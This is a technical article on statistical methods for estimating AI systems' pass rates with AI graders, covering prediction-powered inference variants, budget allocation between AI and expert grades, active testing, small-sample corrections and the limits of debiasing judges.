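Tuned PPI gives the AI grades the same weight on every output, although an evaluator may be good at some topics and useless at others. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) propose leaving out the AI grades where they don't help. Their method, filtered PPI, applies the same filter to the double-graded outputs and to those with only an AI grade, so the estimate stays unbiased.

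Suppose the evaluator in the running example has its usual sensitivity and specificity on the half of the medical questions that are about symptoms, but passes 78% of the answers at random on the other half, which are about drug doses. Over all the questions, ρ² is only 0.08. If the company uses the AI grades only for the symptom questions, the saving doubles to 17%, because the grades on drug doses contain no information about quality and removing them halves the noise.

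In Xu and Sun's own, more extreme example, the predictions rise with the true values in one half of the data and mostly move the opposite way in the other, so the overall correlation is zero. Tuned PPI then gives the predictions no weight and saves nothing. Using only the half where the correlation is positive saves up to 16% of the ground-truth measurements. But the example is artificial. The variable that defines the two halves predicts the true value almost perfectly, and an ordinary regression on it would save far more than the filter.

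Finding the useful half is harder. The company has to identify it from the double-graded outputs, and 200 of them may be too few to tell whether the evaluator grades a topic poorly or made more errors there by chance. Xu and Sun avoid setting aside separate data for this by leaving out each double-graded output in turn when they estimate where the evaluator helps. They prove that, under their assumptions, the filtered estimate is more precise than tuned PPI in large samples. They also report needing substantially fewer labels in simulations and in language model evaluations.

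Theorem 5 doesn't apply to filtered PPI overall, because the method uses the questions' topics as well as the grades. But the theorem still applies within each topic, so filtering can't make the evaluator more useful on questions about symptoms.

### The measurements side by side

The table combines these results with three measurements from earlier sections. An asterisk marks values of τ calculated from ρ². For translation, ρ² is the average over all pairs of systems.

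| Task | Evaluator | Evaluated systems | ρ² | τ | Evaluator compared with the systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries and question answering (Chaganty and colleagues) | Automatic metrics | Systems from 2018 | – | 1.08 to 1.15 | Not comparable |
| MMLU, pass/fail (Dorner and colleagues) | Leading models of 2024 | Models of similar strength | Below 0.5 | Below 2 | Weaker or slightly stronger |
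| MMLU, pass/fail (Dorner and colleagues) | Leading models of 2024 | Llama-2-7B | Above 0.5 | Above 2 | Much stronger |
| MMLU, probabilities (Dorner and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 | Below 0.5 | Below 2 | Weaker |
| MMLU, probabilities (Dorner and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3-70B | Just above 0.5 | Just above 2 | Stronger |
| TruthfulQA (Dorner and colleagues) | Palmyra-X | Llama-2-7B | Below 0.5 | Below 2 | Much stronger |
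| MT-Bench (Dorner and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Six chatbots | Below 0.5 | Below 2, sometimes close | Mostly stronger |
| Chatbot Arena (Chen and colleagues) | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4 and three rivals | 0.02 to 0.22 | 1.02 to 1.28* | Mixed |
| Translation, best metric (Gao and colleagues) | MetricX, COMET | 11 to 17 systems per dataset | 0.09 to 0.19 | 1.10 to 1.23* | Not comparable |
| Translation, median metric (Gao and colleagues) | Various | 11 to 17 systems per dataset | 0.04 to 0.09 | 1.04 to 1.10* | Not comparable |
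| Matching reviewers' points (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*) | GPT-5.4 | Pairs of points, no system | 0.72 | 3.6* | Not comparable |

Three of these results exceed 2, and the frontier condition does not hold for any of them, as Theorem 6 requires for pass/fail grades. When the best models of 2024 graded Llama-2-7B, the condition did not hold because Llama-2-7B failed so many questions. When Llama-3.1-405B graded Llama-3-70B using probabilities, the corresponding condition on soft agreement was narrowly missed.

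GPT-5.4 has the highest value, but matching reviewers' points may be much easier than judging whether those points are correct. The value doesn't depend on any other system's accuracy, so the idea of a frontier doesn't apply.

Savings can be small even when the frontier condition doesn't apply. GPT-4's τ stayed below 2 on MT-Bench and when grading Llama-3-70B, although the theorem allowed more in both cases. Dorner and colleagues found the same in earlier work that applied PPI to model evaluation, where the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% (a τ of 1.5) and never doubled.

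## Dividing the budget and choosing what to grade by hand

The savings described so far are in the number of ground-truth grades, but the money saved also depends on what an AI grade costs. In the running example, 200 ground-truth grades combined with 2,200 AI grades give an estimate as precise as 288 ground-truth grades alone would. If an AI grade costs a hundredth as much as a ground-truth grade, the company pays the equivalent of 222 ground-truth grades, 23% less than the cost of 288. If an AI grade costs a tenth as much, the company pays the equivalent of 420, which is 46% more than the cost of 288.

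The cost ratio, c, is the price of one AI grade divided by the price of one ground-truth grade. It determines how many outputs the evaluator should grade and what share of them should also go to experts. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) work out the best choice of both for a fixed budget.

### The best fixed share

In their method, the AI evaluator grades every output in a random sample, and each output also goes to an expert with probability π. With a for the AI grade and s for the ground-truth grade, each output contributes

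a + (s − a) × k/π,

where k is 1 if an expert grades the output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of these contributions. If π is 10%, an expert checks one output in ten, so every error found there counts ten times. The expected value of k is π, so the expected contribution is s and the estimate is unbiased however bad the evaluator is.

Let M be the average squared difference between the two grades, which for pass/fail grades is the disagreement rate. One contribution has a variance of Var(s) − M + M/π, and one output costs π + c on average, counted in expert grades. Raising π lowers the variance but leaves money for fewer outputs. The best compromise is

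π = √( cM / (Var(s) − M) ),

as long as M is less than Var(s)/(1 + c). If M is larger, the cheap rater isn't worth using, and the company should have experts grade everything.

With raw pass/fail grades, the evaluator in the running example barely meets this condition, since M is 0.14 and the limit is 0.158 when c is 0.01. The best share is 26%, and the company pays 94% of what experts alone would cost for the same precision.

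Rescaling the AI grades helps a lot. If a pass counts as 0.92 and a fail as 0.36, which are the expected ground-truth grades, M drops from 0.14 to 0.106, or (1 − ρ²)Var(s). The price of a given precision is proportional to the cost per output times the variance per output. Relative to experts alone, this is

(π + c) × ( ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/π ).

The minimum is at π = √( c(1 − ρ²)/ρ² ), where

relative cost = ( √(1 − ρ²) + √(cρ²) )².

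This formula follows from Angelopoulos and colleagues' results by the algebra above, though they don't state it. When AI grades are free, the formula reduces to 1 − ρ², the share of ground-truth grades that the company still needs. The table shows how quickly the saving shrinks as AI grades become more expensive. The last column is for an evaluator with a ρ² of one half, the most that the frontier condition allows.

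| Cost ratio (c) | Best share to send to experts | Relative cost, running example | Relative cost if ρ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 0 | 66% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 4% | 69% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 76% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 89% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 44% | almost 100% | 87% |

When an AI grade costs a hundredth as much as an expert's, even the best evaluator that meets the frontier condition saves about 40% of the money rather than half.

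The point at which the evaluator stops paying for itself comes sooner than the condition on M suggests. For the rescaled evaluator in the running example, that condition holds until c reaches 0.5. But it compares the best share with sending every output to an expert and still paying for the AI grades. A company that drops the evaluator doesn't pay for them. Setting the relative cost equal to 1 gives the actual break-even point:

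c = ( 1 − √(1 − ρ²) ) / ( 1 + √(1 − ρ²) ).

An AI grade saves money only if it costs less than 0.10 times as much as a human grade in the running example, or 0.17 times as much when ρ² is one half. When ρ² is 0.02, the lowest value implied by Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena results, an AI grade has to cost less than about 1/200 of what a human vote costs. If the PaperBench judge, which costs about $66 per submission, had the same ρ² as the running example, it would save money only where an expert's grade costs more than about $650.

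The exact share of outputs sent to experts matters less than the price. With c at 0.01, sending half or twice the best share raises the relative cost only from 76% to 79%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* derives a similar square-root rule and calculates that ground-truth labels for about 17% of its outputs would have been best for precision. It used labels for only 5% and still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything.

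A company with several evaluators at different prices also has to decide which to buy grades from. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends tuned PPI to this case, again under a fixed total budget.

### What an extra output costs

The system has to produce each additional output before the evaluator can grade it. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) assumes that the cost of running the models is negligible compared with the cost of human evaluation. The assumption is reasonable for translations or short answers, but less so for an agent that works on a task for hours. According to *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), agents and longer reasoning are substantially increasing the computation spent on each input.

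If one run of an agent costs $20, an AI grade $1 and an expert's grade $100, using experts alone costs $120 per graded output. With the evaluator, every output costs $21 before an expert sees it, so c in the formula is 0.21 rather than 0.01. For the evaluator in the running example, the best plan then sends 64% of the outputs to experts and saves only 3% compared with using experts alone, down from 24%, even though the evaluator's accuracy and the price of its grades haven't changed.

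The budget doesn't have to cover the price of runs if the outputs already exist. For example, a company measuring the pass rate of a system already in use can take outputs from its logs and pay only for grading.

### Sending the doubtful outputs to experts

Evaluators make more mistakes on some outputs than on others, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive the best rule for varying π from output to output. The probability of sending an output to an expert should be proportional to the square root of the evaluator's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Each measured error still has a weight of 1/π, using that output's own π, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

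Suppose the company can divide its outputs into those that are easy to grade and those that are hard. Of every 1,000 outputs, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The totals are the same as in the running example, but most of the evaluator's mistakes are on the hard outputs.

| | Good outputs | Wrong fails | Wrong passes | Expected squared error | Share sent to experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy outputs | 700 | 30 | 10 | 0.04 | 7% |
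| 200 hard outputs | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 18% |

The expected squared errors are for rescaled grades. On easy outputs, a pass counts as 0.99 and a fail as 0.25. On hard outputs, the evaluator is right only half the time, so its grade contains no information and every output counts as 0.5. The square roots of the two errors are 0.2 and 0.5, so hard outputs go to experts 2.5 times as often as easy ones. The shares in the table are optimal for c = 0.01.

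Out of 1,000 outputs, experts then grade about 58 easy ones and 36 hard ones. Each error they find counts about 14 times if the output is easy and between five and six times if it is hard. Including the AI grades, the company pays the equivalent of 104 expert grades and gets the precision of 199 expert grades, so the relative cost is 52%. If it sent the same share of both groups to experts, the relative cost would be 62%.

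The rule can do harm if the company underestimates the evaluator's errors. Suppose the evaluator seems confident about the hard outputs, so the company sends only 2% of them to experts instead of 18%. Each error the experts find there counts 50 times, so the estimate varies widely with how many they happen to find. The relative cost rises to 136%, and the company would have done better with experts alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound on the damage and conclude that overconfidence is the main danger. Being too cautious is safer, but sending nearly everything to experts gives up the savings.

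They also show that for pass/fail grades, the relative cost can't fall much below M + c, which is about 15% in the running example. Reaching that limit would require knowing exactly which AI grades are wrong, and anyone who knew that could reverse them.

### Results on real data

To apply either rule, a company needs to estimate M and the variance of the ground-truth grades. The selective rule also requires an estimate of the expected error on each output. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried taking these estimates from earlier, related evaluations and, separately, from a burn-in phase in which the expensive rater graded the first 200 outputs.

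Their largest reported savings were on Chatbot Arena, where they estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, using estimates from comparisons between other models. The selective rule reached a typical error of five points with only about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone required. But the expensive rater was itself a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each pair. The cheap rater was a small Gemma model that the researchers had trained to predict Gemini's votes. The result shows that a small model can stand in for a larger one, but it is little evidence of how much human grading either could save.

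Human labels were the ground truth for AttributedQA, which tests whether a system's answer is correct and supported by the document it cites. The researchers used a burn-in phase, and both rules again beat the expensive rater alone, but by a smaller margin. On Seahorse, a set of human-rated summaries, the evaluator was so weak that neither rule helped much.

Selective grading was often hardly better than grading a fixed share. Its advantage was fairly small on AttributedQA and the full Chatbot Arena set, and there was almost none on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. The researchers estimated the expected error from the evaluator's own probabilities, treating a score of 0.5 as maximum doubt and a score near 0 or 1 as almost none, but these estimates were poor. When they used the actual error on each output instead, selective grading often did much better. That comparison exaggerates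 what better estimates could achieve, because part of any evaluator's error is unpredictable. Selective grading had a clearer advantage on a version of the Chatbot Arena data limited to the most and least certain quarters of the comparisons.

A burn-in phase can take up much of a small budget. In *Cost estimates available*, a tutorial for the statistics library glide, an AI grade costs 5 cents and a human grade $10. Grading the first 150 conversations both ways for the burn-in costs $1,507.50, about a quarter of the $6,000 budget. Those human grades also count towards the final estimate.

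### Sampling group by group

A simpler way to treat outputs differently is to divide them into groups (strata) in advance. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply tuned PPI separately in each group and weight the results by group size. Each group has its own tuning weight, so the AI grades count for more where the evaluator is reliable. The researchers prove that for averages, the large-sample variance is at most that of ordinary tuned PPI, even if the groups are sampled in proportion to their size. Choosing each group's sample size well can reduce the variance further, but the best sizes depend on quantities that the company has to estimate.

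Part of this gain comes from sampling each group separately, which would help even without AI grades. If experts grade a random sample, the estimate varies partly because the sample may contain too many or too few hard outputs. Sampling the groups separately removes this variation. The table breaks down the gain for the easy and hard outputs described above, with c = 0.01. It assumes that the company can tell the groups apart at no cost and, in the second row, that it knows their sizes.

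| What the company uses | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Experts, one random sample | 100% |
| Experts, sampling hard outputs more often | 83% |
| Experts and AI grades, ignoring the groups | 76% |
| Experts and AI grades, same expert share in both groups | 62% |
| Experts and AI grades, more expert grades for hard outputs | 52% |

Going from the first row to the last would cut a company's costs by almost half, but better sampling alone would save 17%. The evaluator should be credited only with the drop from 83% to 52%.

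Dorner and colleagues therefore leave out the gain from sampling when they test stratified PPI on MMLU. They treat its 57 subjects as groups and calculate the limit on the efficiency factor τ in each. Their factor-of-two theorem still applies to every subject where the frontier condition holds, but a judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in some subjects.

When GPT-4 judged Claude and Llama-3.1-405B, which are both stronger models, τ was higher in most subjects than on MMLU as a whole but never exceeded 2. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, τ exceeded 2 in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in only one with Llama. A few of these values may be due to chance, since each subject has far fewer questions than the whole test.

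### Using AI grades to choose the sample

The evaluator's own grades can also define the groups. In the running example, suppose the company has experts grade 156 of the evaluator's passes and 44 of its fails, then averages the experts' results with weights of 78% and 22%. This estimate averages only expert grades and uses the AI grades to set the weights. With unlimited AI grades, it is as precise as tuned PPI, with a τ of 1.51.

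The company can do better with the same 200 expert grades. The fails are a more even mix of good and bad outputs, so grading an extra fail is more informative than grading an extra pass. The best division follows Neyman allocation, a classical rule that makes each group's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its ground-truth grades. Here that means grading 133 passes and 67 fails, which raises τ to 1.63. This exceeds the limit of 1.51, which assumes random sampling.

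In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much each of these steps adds to the others. They used three datasets of human preferences and the answers of 19 systems on AttributedQA. All the human labels already existed, so the researchers could hide them, reveal only those a method selected, and compare its estimate with the true average. In the main tests, each method could use a quarter of the labels.

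Their simplest method sorts the outputs into ten bins by AI score, has humans label the same share of each bin and takes a weighted average of the labels. On the preference datasets, random sampling had a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than this method's. On AttributedQA, random sampling's error was more than twice as high for over half of the systems, which amounts to a τ above 2 with human ground truth. Those systems date from 2022 or earlier, and checking an answer against its cited source is probably easier than finding the answer and the source, so the frontier condition may well not hold for them.

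This gain comes from the evaluator, even though only human labels enter the estimate. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the evaluator's scores among the outputs.

After sorting, also correcting the estimate with AI scores, as PPI does, helped very little. Even the best possible linear correction in each bin, calculated with all the human labels, reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0 to 5.3%. Sorting and correcting use the same information, so a company can't add up the savings that separate papers report for each.

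Shifting labels towards the bins where the scores suggested more uncertainty helped for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction in error to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, all the answers in the five lowest bins had the same human label, so labels were more useful in the other bins. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were almost 1, which wrongly suggested that nearly all its answers were good. The rule therefore cut that bin's labels from 25 to 5, although people accepted only 77% of the answers.

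Liu and colleagues then made the scores artificially more confident, which increased the error in 26 of 27 tests. Making them less confident reduced it in 20. They recommend starting with equal shares from each bin and changing them only with evidence that it helps. A company with few labels should also use fewer bins. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, one of the preference datasets, using ten bins for each of its four task groups left 30 of the 40 bins with only two labels each. Five bins per group worked better.

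### Active testing

Active testing also chooses which cases to label, but its estimate doesn't use AI verdicts. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the right answer for each input. The method then gives inputs a higher chance of selection if the tested model is likely to do badly on them, and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

Earlier versions of active testing had to retrain the surrogate as new labels arrived, which takes a lot of compute with large models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead keep the surrogate fixed and put a few labelled examples in its prompt. On four text-classification datasets, this reduced the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, which would need about 47% more labels to match it. The surrogate could be much smaller than the tested model. For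 example, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to choose inputs for testing the 70-billion-parameter version.

The method did badly in one case, when Llama 2 70B was both the surrogate and the tested model on a dataset of film reviews. The researchers traced this to a large number of wrong labels. That fits how reweighting works, since a wrong label on an input that looks easy produces a large apparent error with a large weight.

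These gains come from better sampling, because the surrogate, an AI model, is used only to choose which examples to grade by hand. The experiments use older models and short classification tasks, where a surrogate can list every possible answer. The 2026 work on approximate Neyman allocation extends active testing to tasks where models write free text.

Active testing can also reduce the number of times the tested model has to run, because the surrogate's predictions can replace the tested model's when choosing inputs. The tested model then runs only on the selected inputs. PPI needs an output from the tested model for every AI grade, so when agent runs are expensive, this difference could matter more than the number of labels. Berrada and colleagues point out that the same approach works when an answer key already exists. In that case it saves only runs, because the labels are already available.

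### Which ground-truth grades can be reused

An answer key works for any system that answers the same questions, so reusing it costs almost nothing. But an expert's verdict on a medical answer applies only to that answer, so the company needs new verdicts when it updates its system and gets different answers.

Reusing an answer key makes ground truth cheaper and the evaluator less worthwhile. If a company tests ten systems with one expert-written key, each ground-truth grade costs a tenth as much. If the evaluator has to grade every system's answers separately, a cost ratio of 0.01 rises to 0.1, and the saving in the running example falls from 24% to almost nothing. The ratio doesn't change if the evaluator also writes one reusable answer key, as the judges did in the MMLU experiments.

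Tests for code are reusable in the same way, with the weaknesses described earlier. Human preferences usually aren't, because the company can't use a vote between two chatbots' answers to judge a third chatbot. A reference answer or a rubric is partly reusable. The expert writes it once, but a person or a model still has to compare each new output with it, and if a model does, its verdicts are AI grades.

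The evaluator's errors can change from one system to the next, so verdicts on old systems can't safely be used to correct its scores for a new system. But *Causal Judge Evaluation* shares one set of ground-truth labels among several systems. Under its rule, the best total number of labels grows with the square root of the number of systems, so four systems justify twice as many labels as one, or half as many per system. Sharing labels works only if a given judge score corresponds to the same quality for every system.

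Berrada and colleagues note that evaluation data can leak into the data used to train new models, so developers have to keep collecting new questions. Answers to leaked questions can still be graded correctly with an answer key, but the pass rate on those questions no longer shows how well the system would do on new ones.

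## Keeping the estimate valid: small samples and changing evaluators

An estimate that uses an AI evaluator can be wrong even when its reported standard error is small. The formulas for tuned PPI treat the tuning weight and the variances as known, but the company has to estimate them from its double-graded outputs. If it has only a few dozen of these outputs, or if they came from a different system or were graded by a different evaluator, the saving it claims may not be real.

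### Too few double-graded outputs

Tuned PPI adds λ(A − A′) to the experts' average, so any error in the estimated λ also affects the result. With n double-graded outputs and unlimited AI grades, this error increases the variance by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/n. The evaluator helps only if (1 − ρ²)(1 + 1/n) is below 1, that is, if ρ² exceeds 1/(n + 1). With 15 double-graded outputs, this threshold is about 0.06, far below the 0.34 of the running example. With the 45 known votes in Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test, it is 0.02, about as high as the lowest ρ² among their judges.

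A confidence interval that is too narrow is a bigger danger. The company chooses the weight that minimizes the variance in its own sample, so that sample makes the estimate look more precise than it is. If grades were normally distributed, a 95% interval calculated this way from 15 double-graded outputs would contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

Pass/fail grades can cause larger errors. Suppose an evaluator's only mistake is passing bad outputs, which it does for 5% of all outputs. In about 21% of samples of 30, it will agree with the experts every time. The measured bias is then zero, so the PPI estimate is almost exactly the average AI grade. With 2,000 more AI grades, the reported standard error is about 0.8 points, although the actual bias is five points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests adding two imaginary outputs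 to such a sample, one wrongly passed and one wrongly failed by the evaluator. In this example, that raises the reported standard error to a little over four points.

With small samples, the usual 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the average, is unreliable even without an AI evaluator. In Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail evaluations with pass rates from 2% to 98%, it contained the true value only 69% of the time with 15 outputs and 80% with 30. The Wilson interval, an older alternative for proportions, contained it about 96% of the time at both sample sizes.

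### What the simulations found

Arawjo's software library, evalstats, makes two changes to tuned PPI for small samples. First, it resamples the double-graded outputs 800 times, finds the share of resamples in which the evaluator's weight is at least one half, and moves the estimated weight towards that share. With 20 double-graded outputs, the result is the average of the estimate and the share, and with more outputs it is closer to the estimate. Second, the library adds the uncertainty in the weight to the standard error. These changes can make it slightly harder to detect real differences when the evaluator is very good.

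Arawjo checked the corrected tests on simulated comparisons with no true difference, where a valid test should report a difference 5% of the time. The nine corrected tests did so 4.4% to 5.3% of the time on average, compared with 15% to 17% for tests on raw AI scores. The highest rate for a corrected test in any single setting was 12.5%, but chance probably explains much of that, because each test was run in about 2,000 settings with only 200 repetitions per setting. On real judges' scores, the corrected tests averaged 4.3% to 5.9% and the uncorrected ones 57% to 97%. These uncorrected rates are close to a worst case because Arawjo deliberately had a different judge score each group being compared.

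Uncorrected tests gave false positives even when the judge agreed closely with humans. On five-point ratings, false positives were most common when standard measures of this agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. When a judge's ratings have less random noise, a small bias towards one group is easier to mistake for a real difference.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. Their average scores differed so much between topics that chance alone would produce such a result about once in 5,000 times. Trained raters had also scored all the essays, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics. The corrected test, using the raters' scores for only 30 essays per topic, found no significant difference either. Arawjo repeated the random choice of essays 300 times, and the corrected test gave a false positive in 5% of the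 repetitions. Adding the models' scores made the 30 human scores per topic about as informative as 47 human scores alone.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 double-graded outputs per system and sets a hard minimum of 15. The evaluator should have a ρ² of at least 0.4, and below 0.2 it isn't worth using. But 30 outputs are too few to check either limit, since the standard error of ρ² in the running example would be about 0.21. The pass rate would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 6.0 points for tuned PPI, compared with 7.3 for the experts' grades alone. Thirty outputs are enough to keep false positives near 5%, but a company that wants to distinguish systems a few points apart needs hundreds.

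*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* sets no minimum sample size. In its simulations of two systems five points apart, tuned PPI's 95% intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even with poor judges, as long as each system had its own double-graded outputs. It recommends publishing p, q and p + q − 1 with confidence intervals, so readers can see how uncertain these estimates of the judge's accuracy are when the sample is small.

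### Testing whether a system meets a threshold

Sometimes a company only needs to know whether a system is good enough, for example whether its pass rate is above 70%. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents R-AutoEval+, a method for such decisions that works like a series of bets.

The company starts with an imaginary dollar and uses each ground-truth grade to bet that the pass rate is above 70%. With a stake of r, a pass multiplies its money by 1 + 0.3r and a fail multiplies it by 1 − 0.7r. If the pass rate is really 70% or lower, the money can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore stop grading and approve the system once the money reaches $20. This guarantee holds for any sample size, without a normal approximation.

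If the true pass rate is 80%, the best stake reaches $20 after about 116 ground-truth grades. If the company instead bets on PPI-corrected grades, with the running example's evaluator and unlimited AI grades, it needs only about 80 ground-truth grades.

A poor evaluator could make the money grow more slowly, so R-AutoEval+ tries different degrees of reliance on the AI grades, including none, and shifts towards whichever has worked best. If the company splits its dollar equally between bets that use the evaluator and bets that ignore it, it always has at least half of what it would have had by putting the full dollar on the better set. In this example, a useless evaluator would add at most about 27 ground-truth grades to the test. That number stays the same when the company demands more certainty, so it is a smaller share of the total in strict tests, which need more grades. In a small test,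 though, a method like this can only approximately match ordinary evaluation in the worst case.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the AI grades to make the decision and the double-graded outputs to set the cut-off. Suppose the company will release a system only if it can show that fewer than 25% of its outputs are bad. If exactly 25% were bad, the evaluator in the running example would fail 0.7 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% of the outputs, which also happens to be 25%. The company then subtracts a margin for the sampling error in the AI grades and in the estimates of p and q. With 200 double-graded outputs and 2,000 others, the margin is about 4.5 points, so the company can release the system only if the evaluator fails less than 20.5% of the outputs.

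The system in the running example is good enough, because only 20% of its outputs are bad. But the evaluator marks 22% of them as bad on average, so the system will usually miss the cut-off when judged by the evaluator's grades. The table shows how often different methods would approve the system if each has a 5% chance of approving a system exactly at the cut-off.

| Method | Chance of approving the system |
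|---|---|
| *Noisy but Valid* | about 30% |
| 200 ground-truth grades alone | about 50% |
| Tuned PPI | about 65% |
| AI grades with p and q known exactly | about 94% |

*Noisy but Valid* does badly here because its test is a form of the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it too beats ground truth alone only when ρ² is above roughly one half. In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 AI grades, Feng and colleagues also find that versions of PPI detect acceptable systems more often than their test does. They accept this because their test shows how the judge's two error rates affect the decision, which helps in choosing a judge. They claim that the 5% limit on false approvals holds in finite samples. But the margin uses a normal approximation, so the limit may be only approximate when there are very few bad outputs.

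### Borrowing error rates from earlier systems

Knowing p and q exactly would raise the chance of approval from about 30% to 94%, which creates an incentive to measure them once and reuse them. In the running example, 2,000 AI grades alone would then give the standard error of 1.5 points mentioned earlier.

But if specificity has dropped unnoticed from 0.7 to 0.6, the estimate is 3.3 points too high, and its 95% interval contains the true pass rate only about 39% of the time. With 20,000 AI grades, the interval would be narrower and would almost never contain the true rate.

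*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a general formula for this error. If Δp and Δq are the true rates minus the borrowed ones, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates, then

error = [ bΔp − (1 − b)Δq ] / (p + q − 1).

When most outputs are good, a change in sensitivity matters more. If p had fallen from 0.9 to 0.85 while q stayed at 0.7, the estimate would be 6.7 points too low. Any mismatch causes a larger error when the evaluator is weak, because p + q − 1 is small.

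The company could check the borrowed rates on the new system, but this would use up most of the saving. To measure specificity with a standard error of five points, it would need to double-grade about 480 outputs to get about 96 bad ones. With that sample, it would have only a 50% chance of detecting a statistically significant drop if specificity fell from 0.7 to 0.6. The same 480 ground-truth grades would give the pass rate directly, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

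In a test on real answers, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large judged their reasoning with the final answers removed. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw grades put it 13 points behind because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

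Tuned PPI, using separate double-graded answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points. It produced four intervals, one for each combination of two judges and two sample sizes, and three missed the true lead. All four used the same random split of the questions, so one unlucky split could explain the misses.

Comparisons that use borrowed error rates can also be wrong when the two models' rates are similar. On maths questions, the models were almost equally accurate, and their difference in p + q − 1 was not statistically significant. Yet with borrowed rates, Gemma's estimated accuracy was nine points lower, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

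### Assuming only bounds on the error rates

A less risky approach is to assume that p and q lie within certain ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this with constrained maximum likelihood, which works like the maximum likelihood method described earlier but restricts p and q to those ranges. This prevents the estimate from being based on implausible error rates when there are few ground-truth grades.

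The method computes the bounds from the double-graded outputs, using a 75% credible interval for each rate. This is a range that contains the rate with 75% probability given the data. In the running example, the intervals are about 0.87 to 0.92 for p and 0.61 to 0.77 for q. There is about a 44% chance that at least one of the true rates is outside its interval, which can bias the estimate. The method accepts some bias to reduce variance.

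The method's mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of the other methods that did not group the outputs. A 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more ground-truth grades. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group had an error up to about 30% lower than that of its strongest competitor. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels.

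A company could also set the bounds from experience with earlier systems, but the bounds would have to be narrow to replace much grading. Suppose the company is sure that p is between 0.85 and 0.95 and q is between 0.6 and 0.8. If the evaluator passes 78% of the outputs, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 69% to 89%. Two hundred ground-truth grades alone would give a narrower range.

### What AI grades alone cannot reveal

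With no ground-truth grades and no outside knowledge of p and q, the company can't estimate the pass rate, however many AI grades it has. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, show that adding more judges generally doesn't solve this. Pass/fail grades can still rank systems correctly if the judge is better than chance and has the same error rates on every system. Vossler and colleagues prove that a correct ranking is also possible when each judge has the same error rates on every system except itself, as long as there are at least two judges and four systems.

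With three or more possible scores, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose an evaluator gives system A a score of 1 on 40% of its outputs, 2 on 10% and 3 on 50%, for an average of 2.1. System B gets 1 on 20%, 2 on 60% and 3 on 20%, for an average of 2.0. If the evaluator is always right, A is better. But if it scores a quarter of the outputs that deserve a 2 as 1, and makes no other mistakes, the true averages are 2.13 for A and 2.20 for B. The AI scores are the same in both cases, so you can't tell which system is better by collecting more of them.

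*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for judges that compare two answers. Developers often try to remove a preference for long answers by adding a length effect to the statistical model that turns comparisons into scores. But long answers may win more often because they are better or because the judge favors length, and both explanations can predict exactly the same verdicts.

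In 48 sets of real judge verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that the data fitted every possible size of the length effect equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The corrected scores therefore depend on the model's assumption that length and quality are unrelated. When that is roughly true, the correction can help. It increased the share of the five best answers that five cheaper judges identified by 20 to 32 percentage points, but did nothing for the strongest judges. The correction starts to do harm when the correlation between length and quality reaches 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup.

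A small set of answers with trusted grades can show whether the correction brings the scores closer to the truth. With at least ten such answers, Xu and colleagues' test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although they say their sample can rule out only error rates above 6%. Alternatively, developers can show the judge short and long versions of the same content. Any preference between the two must then come from the presentation, so developers can measure the presentation's effect.

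### Checks before reporting a saving

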